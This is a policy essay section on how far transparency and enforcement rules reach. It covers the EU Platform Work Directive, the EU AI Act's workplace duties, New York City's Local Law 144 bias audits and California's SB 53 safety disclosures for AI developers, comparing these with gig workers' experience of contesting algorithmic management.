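Article 17 gives authorities and workers' representatives some figures that do not depend on volunteers. Platforms must tell them how many people work through the platform, on what kind of contract, and which intermediaries it uses. On request, platforms must also give average weekly hours and average income for people who work regularly. From an average of 40 hours and €600 a week, a union could calculate €15 an hour, but it would get the same result if half the riders earned €20 an hour and the other half €10. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain,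 its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, but it kept more than half on some trips. A union should therefore ask for the distribution as well. Article 17 lets representatives request "additional clarifications and details", though a platform could dispute what that covers.

The directive also lets workers' representatives choose an expert to help them examine a matter on which the platform must consult them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it has to pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. Just Eat, with about 2,000 riders in Spain, would easily meet that threshold. A platform with 10,000 self-employed riders and 200 employees might not, because the directive uses "platform worker" only for people who have, or should have, an employment relationship. Whether that platform has to pay would then depend on the presumption of employment, as would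 whether its riders get a works council.

Governments must also train labour inspectors and provide them with technical expertise in algorithmic management, mainly so that they can pursue platforms that misclassify employees as self-employed. The article does not mention checking whether a description of an algorithm is accurate, which a Spanish inspector told Vieira the inspectorate could not do.

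Rodríguez Rodríguez (2026), in *El renovado impulso al diálogo social en la Directiva europea*, stresses how many tasks the directive gives to representatives, from establishing workers' employment status to protecting their data. In workplaces with no representatives, the platform must inform employees directly about major changes to its software, but does not have to consult them or pay for an expert. The directive does make it easier to organise. Platforms must give workers a private, unmonitored channel for contacting each other and their representatives. If a worker plausibly claims that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform has to prove otherwise. These rules address the fear of retaliation that discouraged Spanish riders and drivers from making access requests.

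### From an explanation to a different decision

A platform that suspends a driver must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss them with a contact person and ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Two of the drivers who went to court in Amsterdam still had no adequate explanation after more than three years.

The right may also help a rider whose orders dwindle or stop while her account stays open. According to the preamble, restricting someone's access to jobs counts as restricting the account, and workers may ask about "the lack of a decision". Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no rights by itself. The rider would also need records of which jobs were available and who got them.

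A review leads to a remedy only if the decision infringed the worker's rights. The platform must then correct the decision or pay compensation, and if necessary change the software or stop using it. A rider who lost orders because the software penalised sick leave could probably insist on a correction, but one who lost them because the platform had lawfully doubled the weight given to peak hours would get only an explanation.

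The deadline for correcting a decision can also pass before the platform has to reply to the worker. The platform must reply within two weeks of the worker's request, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March. National laws could fix this by counting both periods from the worker's request.

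A human must make any decision to close or restrict an account. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules should make it harder for platforms to rely on the kind of review that the Amsterdam appeal judges regarded as merely symbolic. But platforms do not have to publish how often their reviewers overrule the software.

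At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how such decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent it. This goes further than any disclosure duty in the rider law because it obliges the platform to act. However, the platform carries out the evaluation itself, so representatives who lack data or expert help may find it hard to dispute a favourable result.

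Workers have to rely on consultation to contest pay and allocation rules that are harsh but legal. The platform must hear their representatives before it introduces or substantially changes a system, but it does not need their agreement. Spanish law already provided for such consultation, so the directive's main additions in Spain would be the expert and a more precise account of the software.

Some of the directive's strongest protections do not depend on anyone reading a document. Platforms may not collect data while people are off work, process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union or strike. The first ban would cover a practice like Foodinho's tracking of off-duty riders. It protects riders who never make a request, although somebody still has to detect violations.

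### What refusal would cost a platform

Authorities can impose fines for breaches of the data protection rules in Articles 7 to 11, which include the duties to inform and explain. The maximum fine is the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. €20 million is more than 2,600 times the maximum under the rider law. Courts can also order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential material, and unions can bring cases on workers' behalf.

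The GDPR's maximum fine does not apply to the duties to consult and to pay for the expert. Governments set the penalties for breaching those duties, and the directive requires only that they be effective, dissuasive and proportionate to factors such as the number of workers affected. A country that kept a flat maximum of €7,500 would struggle to meet that standard for a platform with thousands of riders. Data protection authorities will have to enforce most of the disclosure rules, so the high GDPR maximum will matter only if they take up complaints about dispatch and pay.

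### Four countries out of 27

Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported for EUobserver that all but four member states had missed the deadline. Haász (2026) identifies the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

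Spain's Labour Ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) opened a public consultation on a planned law on 5 August 2026. RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026) reports that the law would extend the rider law to all digital platforms, including those for domestic work and transport. The ministry wrote in its consultation paper that the law would also have to fit a new International Labour Organization convention on platform work, which takes a partly different approach.

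On 5 October the government called an early general election for 29 November, according to Europa Press' *Medidas económicas aprobadas por el Gobierno antes de las elecciones del 29N* (2026). Only proposals from regional parliaments and citizens' initiatives survived the dissolution of parliament, as Europa Press' *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (2026) explains. The ministry does not appear to have published a draft by then, so the next government will probably have to start from the consultation. In the meantime, delivery riders keep their existing rights, but drivers who work through Uber or Cabify have to wait for the rules that would help them most.

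If a government misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company. Under EU law, national courts should still interpret existing laws in line with it as far as they can.

The European Commission can take governments to court if they miss the deadline for a directive. In September 2026 it sent formal letters to governments that had missed deadlines for directives other than the one on platform work and gave them two months to reply, according to *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026). On the day of the deadline for the platform work directive, it only urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Simet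 and Bacciarelli note that the EU's Court of Justice fined Spain €6.8 million, plus €19,700 a day, for its delay in implementing a directive on work-life balance.

Unions also warn, according to Stawiska, that some countries plan to weaken their labour laws. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for reducing workers' protection, but a government could give another reason.

### The AI Act's workplace duties

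The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to employers in every sector but gives workers much less information. Article 26 requires an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a "high-risk" AI system at work, but does not require it to reveal the system's parameters or weights. High-risk systems include software for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring people, and for assigning tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A warehouse worker would learn that AI helps to assign her shifts, but her union would have little to negotiate over.

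Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for people who believe that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the software did not decide alone. The Uber driver who lost in Amsterdam because somebody had interviewed him might therefore have had a claim under the AI Act.

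He would first have to show that Uber's software counted as AI. The Act generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Labour Ministry's delivery rule, with two factors and fixed weights, might therefore not count as AI, even though it determines who gets each order. The Platform Work Directive covers any automated system that helps make significant decisions about workers, whether or not it counts as AI.

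The EU's AI Act gives workers neither the data to check an explanation nor money for an expert. An employer that fails to inform them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but that ceiling doesn't cover Article 86, the right to an explanation, so the penalty for refusing one depends on national law. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk employment systems until 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance to assess.

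### New York's missing audits

New York City has enforced a law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. A rejected candidate could cite the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws.

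An independent audit addresses the problem of checking better than anything in the rider law, but few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. An employer that says its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than an interview can conclude that it does not have to publish anything. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or uses no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published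 audits reported ratios above 0.8. That might mean the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools, and staff on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

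Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for repeated violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of it could cost an employer more than $500,000. Companies had little to fear because the city was unlikely to catch them. When setting a penalty, lawmakers also have to consider who will notice a missing document. Candidates can hardly complain about software that nobody told them about, and inspectors have no list of companies to check if each company can decide privately that the law does not apply to it.

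### Laws aimed at AI developers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to disclose information about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

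There are good reasons to apply the experience of platform work to this law. The developer writes the framework, chooses the tests and describes the results, much as Uber described its own review of dismissals. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure could endanger security. Outsiders do not automatically get the model, the test data or any money for experts. The developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law does not require it to use any. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company subject to the full set of duties. A developer under pressure to release a model before its rivals could decide to pay the penalty, as Glovo did for years.

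Readers of a framework also have no direct way to make a developer change it. Drivers have some bargaining power if enough of them refuse to work, and a works council can at least demand consultation. Someone who thinks a developer's safety threshold is too lax can write to a legislator or stop using the product, which is closer to the position of Colorado's drivers when they sought votes.

The comparison with riders has limits. Riders needed leverage because the company gained from paying them less. An AI developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, through lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation, so officials and researchers may sometimes persuade it without leverage, by pointing out a mistake. This common interest is weaker when the developer would keep the profits from a release and other people would bear most of the risk.

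AI disclosures also have a different audience. Thousands of riders each had a small claim and little time, whereas only a few companies publish frameworks under SB 53, and specialists can compare them line by line. Regulators can use what they learn to write stricter rules. In Colorado, pooled pay data may have helped persuade legislators even though it gave drivers no power to set their own rates. A disclosure law could succeed in this way without directly changing any company's conduct, if lawmakers act on the information.

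SB 53 also makes published promises enforceable. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, whereas a Spanish platform that discloses its dispatch rule remains free to change it. The risk of a penalty gives developers a reason to promise little, and a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate" would be hard to violate, but a court can still hold a company to a specific commitment.

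Employees may be able to check some things that outsiders cannot. The law protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report dangers or violations to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test is in a better position than a rider trying to infer a formula from her orders. The protection is useful only if such employees exist, know what happened and are willing to speak.

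The remaining gap in checking is more serious for AI models than for platform pay. Binns and colleagues could examine trip records from Uber's pay system, and a court can still compensate drivers years later. Catastrophic AI failures may be too rare to leave a pattern, and a lawsuit can't undo one. An outside evaluator would have to find the fault before the developer released the model, or before the developer's own staff relied on it, but SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to invite an evaluator.
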